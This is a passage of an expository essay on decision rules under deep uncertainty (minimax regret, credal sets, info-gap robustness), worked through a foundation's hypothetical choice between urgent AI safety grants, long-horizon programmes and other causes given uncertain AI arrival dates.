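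A funder who has probabilities can also use regret to justify a split. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, square each regret before averaging, so one loss of 80 counts as much as four losses of 40. They describe a trial with 100 successes and 99 failures. The usual rule treats everyone, but it would treat nobody if one success had been a failure. A rule based on squared regret treats 54% of people, and the same change would lower that to 46%.

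Applied to the foundation's figures, the same idea gives A a share of

$$\frac{90^2 p}{90^2 p + 70^2 (1-p)}.$$

This is 41% when $p$ is 0.3 and 71% when $p$ is 0.6. At the threshold probability it is 56.25%, the same as under minimax regret. The trustees could therefore avoid sudden reversals and still use their forecasts.

### Options that nobody chooses

Suppose someone proposes another option, D, an endowment that stays invested for forty years before it spends anything. D is worth 0 if transformative AI arrives early and 150 if it arrives late. Since 150 is now the best result for a late arrival, every other option's regret in that case rises by 60.

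| Whole budget spent on | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| C | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Adding D reverses the trustees' ranking of B and C, so they now choose B instead of C, even though they have learned nothing new about either. An adviser who preferred B could get it funded by putting D on the agenda.

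Even with the original three options, C wins when all three are available but loses to either A or B alone. Between B and C, B's largest regret is 35 and C's is 40, so B wins. Between A and C, A's largest regret is 30 and C's is 55, so A wins. If the foundation had settled on C and then found that safety researchers could not absorb any more money, A would no longer be an option, and the rule would require the foundation to switch to B.

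The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He argued that if a rule selects one option from a list, it should still select that option after a different one is removed. Expected value and maximin pass this test because they score each option on its own.

Allowing splits does not remove the problem. With D on the list, the divided budget gives 43% to A and 57% to D. D would get nothing if it also did 200 units of harm under early arrival, but late regret would still be measured against its 150. Adding D to the list would then cut A's share from 56% to 19%, with the rest going to B.

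Defenders of minimax regret reply that every rule that needs no probabilities has some such fault. The mathematician John Milnor, also in 1954, listed properties one might want from such a rule and showed that no rule could have all of them. Giving each state an equal probability makes the result depend on how finely one divides the states, much as the foundation's choice changed when one forecast became two. Adding a constant to every payoff in one state can change maximin's choice, as with the extinction risk. Minimax regret avoids both faults, but its choice depends on which options are listed.

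Milnor showed that minimax regret still satisfies a weaker condition, under which a new option can change the choice only if it would be the best option in at least one state. In 2011 the economist Jörg Stoye used a condition of this kind in a set of axioms that characterises minimax regret when the list of options can change. Unlike maximin, minimax regret also satisfies independence, which means that combining every option with the same fixed commitment should not alter the choice.

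Independence also has a drawback for the foundation. Suppose half its budget is legally tied to B, and the free half must go to a single option. Minimax regret selects C, just as it did for the whole budget. Maximin switches from C to A, which offsets the commitment to B and guarantees 55 at either date. Minimax regret doesn't take this offset into account because regret depends only on what the free money could do. Many trustees would find maximin's answer more sensible, even though it violates independence.

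Axioms also cannot settle what a funder should care about. *Coping with Inductive Risk* distinguishes axiomatic theory, which proves that certain patterns of choice correspond to certain rules, from consequentialist theory, which starts with the results a planner wants. Manski, who works in the consequentialist tradition, holds that the theorems help interpret choices but do not prescribe them.

A more direct defence accepts that regret depends on the alternatives. If D was available and AI arrives in 2070, funding C forgoes 100 units of good, rather than the 40 it would forgo without D. Critics can answer that adding D raises the late regret of A, B and C by the same 60 units, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. The critics have the stronger argument about how to rank B against C. A foundation that still wants to use the rule should at least settle its list of options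 before calculating regret, include only those it could actually fund, and check whether removing a rejected option changes the result.

### Which dates count as possible

The rule's result also depends on the earliest and latest dates in the table. Suppose the payoffs change linearly between 2030 and 2070, as in the earlier calculation, and the trustees decide that 2060 is the latest possible arrival. In 2060 A is worth 40 and B 70, so the largest late regret from funding A falls from 70 to 30. A's share becomes $90/(90+30)$, or 75%.

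| Dates considered possible | A's share | Largest regret of the split | Choice without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030-2070 | 56.25% | 39.4 | C |
| 2030-2060 | 75% | 22.5 | A |
| 2030-2050 | 100% | 0 | A |
| 2035-2070 | 50% | 35 | C |

Dates in the middle of the range don't affect the allocation, because the regret of any split between A and B is greatest at either the earliest or the latest date. Adding 2038, Ord's median, to a table that already contains 2030 and 2070 would not change the allocation. A planner who uses probabilities would give these middle dates the most weight.

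On these straight lines, A's share equals the fraction of the range that falls before the middle of 2052, when B overtakes A. If every date in the range is equally likely, that fraction is also the probability that A is the better choice. Although the trustees have not stated a forecast, their choice of range influences the grant much as a forecast would.

The trustees also can't easily choose a range without thinking about probabilities. A trustee who excludes the far end of Ord's forecast as too remote is judging its likelihood, and one who includes it must estimate what a safety grant made now would be worth in the next century. *Coping with Inductive Risk* accepts that the list of states is subjective but denies that it is arbitrary, since it should come from plausible theory combined with the available data. This requirement rules out fanciful dates but does not settle whether to stop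 at 2060 or 2070, a difference worth almost 19 million dollars to A.

The rule gives every date in the range full weight, however unlikely it is. If the trustees learned that late arrival had only a 1% chance, minimax regret would still give B 43.75% of the budget, resulting in a loss of 39.4 in the other 99% of cases. Applying the rule to a set of probabilities instead of a set of dates reduces this problem.

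The scale of the payoffs can outweigh all these considerations. If counting a trillion future people raises A's early payoff to over 12,000, A's share under minimax regret rises above 99%. Under expected value, the threshold probability likewise falls below 1%. Trustees therefore can't escape arguments about very large stakes by switching to minimax regret, which gives those stakes just as much influence.

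### An application to safety research

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to a related decision. A regulator must fix how an AI laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers during a period of rapid AI progress. The regulator must do this before knowing how safety research works. At full speed, with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% figure from forecasters' judgement and treats it as part of a scenario.

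The model has 13 candidate technologies for safety research. They differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models and whether it benefits from growth in the laboratory's total computing power. They also differ in whether safety work makes AI more capable as a side effect, which Gan calls spillover, and in whether danger continues after the period ends. For each technology, Gan finds the lowest probability of catastrophe that a regulator who knew the technology could achieve with fixed shares. Regret is the number of percentage points by which the probability of catastrophe exceeds that minimum.

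The main case allows customers to lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received during the period, and allows no advance in capability to come more than 12 months late. Gan also assumes full redeployment, so customers can immediately use the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end. The minimax regret choice is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers, and its largest regret is 5.9 points. In the ten technologies without spillover, the regret is at most 0.15 points, even if customers cannot use the freed computing power.

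Spillover matters so much because it changes the safety share an informed regulator would choose. If safety work also speeds up capability research, customers lose less from a given safety share, so the regulator would choose a larger one. Learning whether spillover exists would cut the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether safety research has weak productivity would leave it at 5.9. A regret table can therefore show which uncertainty is worth resolving, even when it doesn't settle the choice.

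A policy can have little regret and still leave a high risk. For the technology whose danger continues at its full rate after the period ends, the chosen shares leave a 99.25% probability of catastrophe, yet their regret is zero because no other fixed shares within the spending limit would do better. A regulator who looked only at the regret figures would miss that the spending limit was the main problem.

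The comparison also depends on the unit of regret. Going from a 50% to a 51% probability of catastrophe counts as one point of regret, and so does going from 98% to 99%, even though the second change halves the chance of survival. Gan acknowledges that measuring regret by accumulated hazard, which would reflect that difference, could change the ranking in the most dangerous cases. Regret also rises with larger budgets, reaching 7.8 points at the largest budget under full redeployment. The comparison covers only fixed shares in steps of half a percentage point, so the gain from a more flexible policy might be larger than these figures suggest.

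Gan treats the technology of safety research as uncertain, but not the arrival date. The full-speed period lasts 18 months in all 13 cases, and the results are the same whether it begins in 2030 or 2070. Gan's finding that one policy comes close to the best under most technologies is therefore no evidence that one allocation would do so at every arrival date, and no allocation in the foundation's table does.

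### An application to climate policy

Climate economists have used minimax regret on a much larger table. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) combined published components into 100 models of the climate and the economy. The models differ in their projections of population, growth and emissions, and in their estimates of the climate's response, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. The researchers calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each model, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They then tested every policy under every model and looked for the policy whose largest regret was smallest.

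That policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, whereas about 80% of the candidates take longer. Across the 100 models, peak warming under this policy averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all combinations of policy and model, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C.

The policy is strict because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case. The foundation's losses from its two possible mistakes, 90 and 70, are much closer together, so its allocation stays near the middle.

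Most of the highest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, an effect that economists still dispute. The recommendation could therefore depend on a few extreme models, just as the foundation's split depends on the last date in its range. To check, Rennels and colleagues also ranked the policies by average regret. The policy with the lowest average regret also reached zero emissions in 2050, though it was slower to start removing carbon dioxide from the air afterwards.

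They contrast these results with a policy that maximises expected welfare when all 100 models are equally likely. That policy reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later, and they attribute the difference to a shift from maximising expected outcomes to avoiding regret. The result for average regret makes that explanation doubtful. A policy's average regret is the average of the best achievable results minus the policy's own average result. The average of the best achievable results is the same for every policy, so with equal weights, ranking by average regret should match ranking by average payoff. In the foundation's table, A, B and C have average regrets of 35, 45 and 47.5 and average payoffs of 60, 50 and 47.5, so each pair adds up to 95.

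Something else must therefore explain why the climate policy with the lowest average regret differs from the one with the highest expected welfare. The two calculations may use different units, or the difference may arise because the expected-welfare policy was not among the 100 candidates. Until the cause is known, the thirty-year gap is a poor measure of how much minimax regret alone changes a recommendation.

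## Credal sets: using a range of probabilities instead of one

A credal set is a compromise between minimax regret, which ignores how unlikely an arrival date is, and expected value, which needs a single probability. It contains every probability distribution consistent with the evidence, and the trustees evaluate each option under all of them. The foundation's table has only two arrival dates, so each distribution is described by one number, the probability $p$ of early arrival. In the example, the trustees agree only that $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.7.

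### Building the set from forecasters who disagree

Forecasters publish curves over many years, so the trustees must first convert each curve into a value of $p$. With the straight-line payoffs used earlier, they can cap each wait from 2030 at 40 years, as before, then take the average, divide it by 40 and subtract the result from 1. For example, an average wait of 20 years gives $p = 0.5$. The results are approximate because the published percentiles leave gaps.

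| Forecast | Event | Equivalent $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation is automatable | Just under 0.2 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 0.37 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 0.52-0.59 |
| Kokotajlo, as quoted by Ord | AI matches top experts at cognitive tasks | 0.85 |

A range from 0.2 to 0.7 excludes only Kokotajlo's forecast. If civilisation took about seven years to change after expert-level AI arrived, his probability would fall to about 0.7 and fit within the range. The trustees therefore have to decide what his forecast implies about transformative AI before deciding whether to include it in the set.

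Duplicate forecasts distort a credal set less than they distort an average. Under equal weighting, replacing one forecast of 0.3 with versions of 0.28 and 0.32 switched the grant from A to B. In a credal set, the same change only moves the lower edge from 0.3 to 0.28. Outliers distort a credal set more. One forecaster with a $p$ of 0.02 would hardly affect the average of twenty forecasts, but would lower the bottom of the foundation's range from 0.2 to 0.02.

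So the trustees need a way to decide which distributions to include. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a proposal by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin to score each distribution for reliability and use only those that score high enough. For AI timelines, the trustees could require that a forecast have a published method and predict an event defined similarly to transformative AI. They could also favour forecasters with a good record on short-range questions.

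They must also decide whether to include probabilities that fall between the forecasts. If one forecaster gives 0.3 and another 0.6, it is not obvious that 0.45 belongs in the set, since nobody proposed it. Isaac Levi required a credal set to be convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of its members. Richard Jeffrey argued against this requirement, and Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, finds his reasons convincing. The dispute affects only some choice rules.

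It is harder to settle where the range should begin and end. The philosopher Roger White proposed that a person's range should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. For the arrival of AI, that could be almost everything from 0 to 1. The principle is also false in general. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a counterexample from James Joyce, in which someone draws a coin from an urn where every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. The drawn coin could have any bias, yet the symmetry of the urn justifies a probability of exactly one half for heads. Joyce offered no precise principle to replace White's, and Mogensen concludes that nobody yet has a workable account of how wide a range the evidence requires.

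Statisticians often set the boundaries of the set by convention. *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* (Pflug and Pohl, 2017) lists several methods, such as including every bell curve whose mean and variance lie within stated limits. The trustees could likewise include every timeline curve with a median between 2035 and 2060 and a spread within some limit. Another method, also used in info-gap analysis, is to include every distribution within a certain distance of a best estimate.

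### What the choice rules select

Each option's expected value is linear in $p$, so its highest and lowest values occur at the ends of the range. The last column shows regret relative to the best option for the same $p$.

| Whole budget spent on | Expected value at $p = 0.2$ | Expected value at $p = 0.7$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: urgent AI safety work | 36 | 76 | 38 |
| B: long-horizon programme | 74 | 34 | 42 |
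| C: quick-payoff work outside AI | 49 | 46.5 | 29.5 |

Suppose first that the budget must go to a single option. Under E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected value for at least one $p$ in the set. This rule permits A, which is best when $p$ is above 0.4375, and B, which is best when $p$ is below that. It excludes C, which is never best.

Maximality rejects an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value for every $p$ in the set. It keeps C as well as A and B. A beats C only when $p$ is above about 0.35, and B beats C only when $p$ is below about 0.53, so neither beats C across the whole range.

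Mogensen regards this as a fault in maximality, since it can permit an option that is not the best under any probability the chooser takes seriously. But E-admissibility has an odd feature too. It would permit C if the only alternative were A, because C is better than A at 0.2, or if the only alternative were B, because C is better than B at 0.7. When all three are available, it forbids C, even though neither A nor B is clearly better than C. Mogensen leans towards maximality partly for this reason.

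Neither rule produces a single choice here. A cautious funder can get one from $\Gamma$-maximin, which picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. That option is C, at 46.5. Minimax regret also selects C, because C's largest regret, 29.5, is smaller than that of any other option.

C loses its place once the trustees can split the budget with proportional returns. An even split between A and B, worth 55 at either date, beats C for every $p$. The same is true of any money within a mixture, so all four rules now give C nothing. If A's share is $x$ and B gets the rest, the expected value is

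$$x(20 + 80p) + (1-x)(90 - 80p).$$

At $p = 0.4375$ this is 55 whatever the value of $x$, so every split of A and B is E-admissible. This result depends on the set containing 0.4375. If the set contained only the two forecasts 0.3 and 0.6, giving everything to B would be best under one and giving everything to A under the other, so no split would be E-admissible. If the set also had to be convex, it would include 0.4375 and every split would be E-admissible again. Every split is maximal in either case.

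Giving A 50% maximizes the lowest expected value, at 55. If A gets more, the worst case is $p = 0.2$, where the expected value is below 55. If A gets less, the worst case is $p = 0.7$, where the expected value is also below 55.

Minimax regret gives a slightly different split. At $p = 0.7$ each unit of budget missing from A costs 42, and at $p = 0.2$ each unit missing from B costs 38. The largest regret is smallest when the two are equal:

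$$42(1-x) = 38x, \quad \text{so } x = 0.525.$$

A's share is the fraction of the probability range above the threshold of 0.4375. The largest regret is about 20, half of the 39.4 when the rule used dates without probabilities. The rule also no longer wastes money on remote possibilities. If every admitted forecast put the chance of late arrival at 5% or less, A would receive the whole budget.

### How growing ambiguity leads to equal shares

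The even split in the example resembles a common habit among investors. Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory, put half his contributions in bonds and half in shares, explaining that "my intention was to minimize my future regret". Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011) tell this story in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* and prove that an equal split can be the right answer for an investor who distrusts every model.

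Their investor has a best guess at the joint distribution of losses on $N$ investments but also takes seriously every distribution within a distance $\kappa$ of it. The distance (known as the Kantorovich or Wasserstein distance) is the least average amount by which outcomes must shift to turn one distribution into the other. The investor then chooses the shares $w$ that minimise risk under the worst distribution in this set. For a broad class of risk measures, the worst-case risk is

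$$R(w) + C\kappa\lVert w \rVert.$$

Here $R(w)$ is the risk under the best guess, $C$ is a constant that depends on how the investor measures risk, and $\lVert w \rVert$ measures how concentrated the shares are, with its smallest value when all shares are equal. As $\kappa$ grows, concentration matters more than the best guess, and the best allocation approaches equal shares.

For a funder who measures risk by expected loss alone, $C$ is 1 and $\lVert w \rVert$ is the largest single share. At $p = 0.6$, the foundation's expected values for options A, B and C are 68, 42 and 47. Suppose the trustees fear that these values could be wrong by up to $\kappa$ units in total. In the worst case, the whole error falls on an option with the largest share.

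| Possible error $\kappa$ | Best worst-case allocation |
|---|---|
| Below 21 | Everything to A |
| Between 21 and 31 | Half to A, half to C |
| Above 31 | A third to each |

*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* applies the theorem to donations, and commenters on the paper wondered whether the theorem depends on an aversion to variance. It doesn't in this calculation, because the funder cares only about expected payoffs, and its caution comes entirely from planning for the worst case.

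C gets a third of the budget here but nothing under the credal set for arrival dates. In the earlier calculation, the trustees knew what each option would achieve at each date and doubted only the dates. Here they doubt the payoffs, and spreading the money limits the damage from an error in any one of them. So the 50% that worst-case expected value gave to A comes from the symmetry between A's and B's payoffs, as with maximin, and not from the theorem.

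The theorem also requires returns to be proportional to spending and the error to be able to affect every option to a similar degree. If the trustees had good evidence about vaccination and almost none about the other two options, the theorem would not imply equal shares. Pflug and colleagues note that their results also do not guarantee equal shares under the Kullback-Leibler distance, another common measure of how far apart two distributions are.

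Equal shares can also be optimal when the ambiguity is far from extreme. Pflug and colleagues tested the theorem on weekly returns from seven market indices between 2007 and 2010. For an investor concerned with the average of the worst losses, equal shares became optimal at a $\kappa$ of 0.026, about a third of the level at which their formula guarantees it.

Doubt about how the options' payoffs are related has the opposite effect. Pflug and Pohl consider an investor who knows how each asset might perform but not whether the assets will do badly together. As this doubt grows, the investor does better to concentrate the money in whichever asset is safest on its own, because in the worst case all the assets fail at once and spreading the money offers no protection. Maximin likewise allocated everything to A once the trustees no longer knew how A's payoff was related to B's.

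*Even Allocation Strategy* uses the theorem to argue against paralysis. If doing nothing is just one of $N$ equally uncertain options, it should receive only $1/N$ of the money. But the foundation measures every payoff against leaving the money unspent, so doing nothing has a known payoff of zero. In the calculation above, once $\kappa$ exceeds 157, the sum of the three expected values, the worst-case rule leaves all the money unspent. Carassus and Wiesel (2023), in *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization*, prove a related result, in which an investor moves towards the strategy with the smallest norm as ambiguity grows. That strategy is usually equal shares for someone who must spend a fixed budget, but it may be to invest nothing for someone who has that option.

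### The case for a range

Elga rejects imprecise probabilities but gives an example of why people want them. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and more computing power would not help, because the evidence is too unspecific. Levi wrote that a precise number can be unwarranted and arbitrary in such cases. Peter Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision. Joyce holds that a person with incomplete evidence should refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all, rather than spread probability evenly over the possibilities.

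Spreading probability evenly gives different results depending on what it is spread over. Suppose the trustees know only that transformative AI is between 10 and 40 years away. If every wait in that range is equally likely, the chance of arrival within 20 years is one third. The trustees could equally well consider the speed of progress, which would cover between a fortieth and a tenth of today's remaining distance each year. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance of arrival within 20 years is two thirds. Chandler sets out the general form of this paradox. A credal set that includes both figures avoids an arbitrary choice between them, which would determine whether the foundation chose A or B.

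Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's rule of choosing by worst-case expected value also accounts for a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black makes both preferences correct. The worst-case rule does, for a prize of 100 dollars:

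| Bet | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|
| Red | $33 |
| Black | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33 |
| Black or yellow | $67 |

People still disagree about whether these preferences are reasonable or just common. They are at least understandable, because a bettor knows the odds of "black or yellow" but not of "red or yellow."

### Elga's pair of bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on imprecise ones. Suppose a bookmaker offers a trustee two bets in quick succession and describes both in advance. One wins 15 dollars if AI arrives late and loses 10 if it arrives early, and the other wins 15 dollars if AI arrives early and loses 10 if it arrives late. Accepting both guarantees a profit of 5 dollars, so refusing both is a mistake whatever the trustee believes about AI.

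Someone with a single probability never makes this mistake, because they would refuse the bet against early arrival only if $p$ were at least 0.6 and the bet on it only if $p$ were at most 0.4. But with a range from 0.2 to 0.7, each bet has a positive expected value at one end of the range and a negative one at the other. Both E-admissibility and maximality therefore permit the trustee to refuse each bet when it comes up.

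The same thing could happen to the foundation. Suppose the trustees allocate half the budget in March, choosing between A and C, and half in September, choosing between B and C. Each time, C is better for some $p$ in the set, so they may choose it. If they choose C both times, the whole budget is worth 45 or 50, depending on the arrival date. Choosing A in March and B in September would have made it worth 55 at either arrival date.

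Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. One is for the trustees to act on the midpoint of the range, 0.45, which favours A. But evidence too vague to justify a probability of exactly 0.45 also seems too vague to require anyone to bet as if that were the probability. Another is to say that refusing one bet narrows the range, so that the trustees then accept the other. But they would then be changing their opinion about AI without any new evidence, like someone who becomes confident that it will rain because they put on a raincoat.

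A trustee could also form a plan, or judge the two choices as a sequence. Elga replies that refusing the second bet has the same monetary consequences whether or not the bookmaker offered the first. He sees no reason why the earlier offer should make a difference to a trustee who cares only about money.

Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Mogensen mentions the less drastic response of denying that a sequence of choices must be rational if each choice in it is. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

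Chandler gives the most specific reply. He proves that a person who follows the worst-case rule will accept at least one bet if they know they will still be rational and hold the same beliefs when the second offer comes. With the range from 0.2 to 0.7, the trustee can reason backwards. If they have accepted the first bet, which is against early arrival, they would accept the second, because accepting it guarantees a total of 5 dollars while refusing it risks an expected loss of 2.50. If they have refused the first bet, they would also refuse the second, because its expected loss could be as much as 5 dollars. They would then end up with nothing, so accepting the first bet is better.

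Elga originally included worst-case rules among those that permit refusing both bets. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) lists the passage on Gärdenfors and Sahlin's version of such a rule among the paper's errors. But Chandler also proves that E-admissibility and maximality can still permit refusing both, even with full foresight. Chandler's defence of imprecise probabilities therefore requires giving up these more permissive rules.

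For the foundation, the objection is mainly a reason to decide on the whole budget at once. Trustees who compare complete allocations will see that an even split beats C under every probability, so even the permissive rules exclude C. The board cannot always do this, because it cannot always bind its successors, and the problem returns in a harder form when grants run for many years.

### Indecision and arbitrary edges

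A rule that permits A, B and C is of little help to trustees who have to choose a grant. The trustees are not indifferent between the options, because a small improvement to one would then decide the choice, whereas adding 5 to both of A's payoffs would leave all three permissible under maximality. Defenders can reply that a rule should not create a preference when the evidence supports none, which Mogensen considers maximality's main attraction. That is a good reason to acknowledge the limits of the evidence, but the trustees still need some other basis for the grant.

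The trustees can reach a single choice by adding a second rule. Levi's theory includes a further stage that depends on the chooser's values. If the trustees apply E-admissibility first, they are left with A and B. If they then compare worst cases, they choose A, whose lowest expected value is 36 against B's 34. They would have chosen C if they had applied the worst-case rule without E-admissibility first. So the order of the rules matters when the budget can't be split. When it can, both procedures lead to an even split.

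The charge of arbitrary edges has more force against some rules than others:

| Range for $p$ | A's share by worst-case expected value | A's share by minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2-0.7 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 0.2-0.6 | 50% | 40.6% |
| 0.3-0.7 | 50% | 65.6% |
| 0.2-0.85 (Kokotajlo admitted unadjusted) | 50% | 63.5% |
| 0.45-0.7 | 100% | 100% |

Worst-case expected value gives an even split whenever the edges lie on either side of 0.4375, whether the range runs from 0.43 to 0.45 or from 0 to 1. But the split changes abruptly when an edge crosses that threshold, so raising the lower edge from 0.43 to 0.45 moves 50 million dollars from B to A. Under minimax regret, the split changes gradually, so every disagreement about an edge affects the grant.

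One response is to make the set fuzzy, so that a distribution can belong to it by degrees. Other theories, which Helgeson surveys, attach weights to the distributions in the set. Both proposals avoid treating 0.69 and 0.71 completely differently. But the trustees would then have to choose the degrees or weights, and they turned to a credal set because they could not justify such numbers.

A better reply is that the edges are arbitrary, but a small mistake about an edge does less harm than a small mistake about a single probability. Lowering the upper edge from 0.7 to 0.6 changes the minimax regret split, but this loses at most 5 units of expected value at any probability in the original range. A funder who maximises expected value and wrongly puts $p$ just above the threshold instead of just below it gives everything to A instead of B, which loses 38 units if $p$ is really 0.2.

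### Cluelessness about long-run effects

So far the trustees have doubted the arrival date but trusted the payoff table. Mogensen questions the payoffs, including rankings of causes that seem much more secure than any timeline forecast. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about 7,500 dollars on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could do as much good as saving a young child's life for between 757 and 3,197 dollars, which makes it clearly the better choice if only direct effects count.

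The indirect effects are much harder to judge. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it by leading parents to have fewer children, and there are studies supporting both possibilities. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Each of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction. People also disagree about whether additional happy lives are good in themselves.

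Even a tiny change in extinction risk could outweigh the direct benefit of bednets. At GiveWell's least favourable figure, spending 100 million dollars on bednets does as much good as saving about 31,000 young lives. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, an increase in extinction risk of about 3 in a trillion would cancel the entire benefit. If the credal set includes a distribution on which bednets raise the risk by that much more than granting wishes does, maximality does not require a donor to prefer either option.

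The Rethink Priorities researchers suggested that unknown effects might cancel out for plans disrupted by AI. This reasoning works when there is no more reason to expect harm than benefit. The philosopher Hilary Greaves pointed out that other cases involve specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, which she called complex cluelessness. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes what Greaves called the sceptical response, which is to estimate the long-run effects as well as possible and choose the option with the highest expected value. Greaves allowed that this may be correct in the end, but Mogensen calls it naive because he doubts that any precise estimate can adequately reflect such evidence. Lewis's title suggests a middle position, in which a person has a best estimate but recognises that it is fragile and could easily change with further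 thought.

Mogensen includes efforts to reduce the risk of extinction from AI among those that lack good evidence of success, and he expects that maximality will not make them obligatory either. *Should you go with your best guess?* raises the broader possibility that we have no reason to consider most interventions good, bad or exactly neutral for the far future in expectation. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness* objects that Mogensen understates the uncertainty because he leaves out considerations that nobody has thought of yet.

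In the foundation's table, this would turn each payoff into a range that might extend below zero. A's payoff could be negative if safety research also helped developers build dangerous systems sooner. If all three options could do net harm, maximality might permit leaving the money unspent, and the worst-case rule might require it. Narrowing the range of arrival dates would not solve this, because a trustee who knew that AI would arrive in 2030 would still not know how the grants would affect later centuries.

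The argument depends on the credal set being wide enough. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove this and appeals instead to an intuition that he thinks most people share. The argument also depends on giving the distant future enormous weight. Trustees who count only effects in the next hundred years, as some of Rethink Priorities' worldviews do, can still say that bednets do more good than granting wishes, but only by setting aside the effects that Mogensen believes matter most.

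E-admissibility may restore some rankings without such a limit. Suppose a distribution makes bednets harmful because they increase the population. On that distribution, paying for family planning would probably do more good than granting wishes. If every distribution that counts against bednets also favours some such alternative, granting wishes is never the best option and E-admissibility forbids it, although maximality may still permit it. Mogensen doubts that reliable alternatives always exist, since family planning programmes can fail or have harmful side effects. He is inclined to believe the usual charity rankings, but knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

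## Info-gap analysis: how wrong the forecast can be before the choice fails

Trustees who use a credal set have to justify its bounds. With info-gap analysis, they can leave the bounds unspecified and calculate how far off a single best estimate could be before each option falls short. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed the method from his work on the reliability of mechanical structures. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* lists later applications in conservation, medicine, economics, finance and homeland security. There appears to be no published info-gap study of AI timelines, so this section uses the foundation's invented figures.

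### Robustness

Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* defines an info-gap as the difference between what people know and what they need to know to make a reliable decision. To measure how much this gap matters, the trustees need a best estimate, a nested family of errors around it, and a required level of performance.

Suppose the trustees' best estimate of the probability of early arrival is 0.6. The family of errors consists of the nested ranges from $0.6-h$ to $0.6+h$, where $h$ can be any size. The ranges stop at 0 and 1 only because probabilities do. Any single range would be a credal set, but the trustees don't have to pick one. The requirement, $r$, is the lowest expected value they will accept.

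If $V_c(p)$ is the expected value of option $c$, its robustness is the largest error at which it still meets the requirement in the worst case:

$$\hat{h}_c(r) = \max\left\{h \ge 0 : \min_{|p-0.6| \le h} V_c(p) \ge r\right\}.$$

A does worst at the bottom of the range, where it is worth $68-80h$. B and C do worst at the top, where they are worth $42-80h$ and $47-5h$. Setting each of these equal to $r$ gives

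$$\hat{h}_A = \frac{68-r}{80}, \qquad \hat{h}_B = \frac{42-r}{80}, \qquad \hat{h}_C = \frac{47-r}{5}.$$

A negative result means the option fails even if the estimate is exactly right. An option that meets the requirement at every probability from 0 to 1 can tolerate any error.

| Requirement | A | B | C | Even split of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 55 | 0.1625 | Fails | Fails | Any error |
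| 50 | 0.225 | Fails | Fails | Any error |
| 46 | 0.275 | Fails | 0.2 | Any error |
| 45.6 | 0.28 | Fails | 0.28 | Any error |
| 45 | 0.2875 | Fails | Any error | Any error |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.025 | Any error | Any error |

Each column gives one option's robustness curve. On all such curves, as Ben-Haim and Cogan describe in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, robustness falls as the requirement rises and reaches zero when the requirement equals the predicted result. A's predicted value is 68, so trustees who insist on 68 leave no room for error. For every 8 units they lower the requirement, A can tolerate a further error of 0.1.

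With C, the trustees need to give up only half a unit for the same gain, so the curves cross. A is more robust above 45.6, and C is more robust below it. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls this a preference reversal and considers it typical of choices between a promising innovation and a familiar method. The innovation, here A, looks better on the best estimate but could also turn out worse, so the right choice depends on how much the chooser needs. Near the crossing, the two options are almost equally robust, and the trustees have to decide on other grounds.

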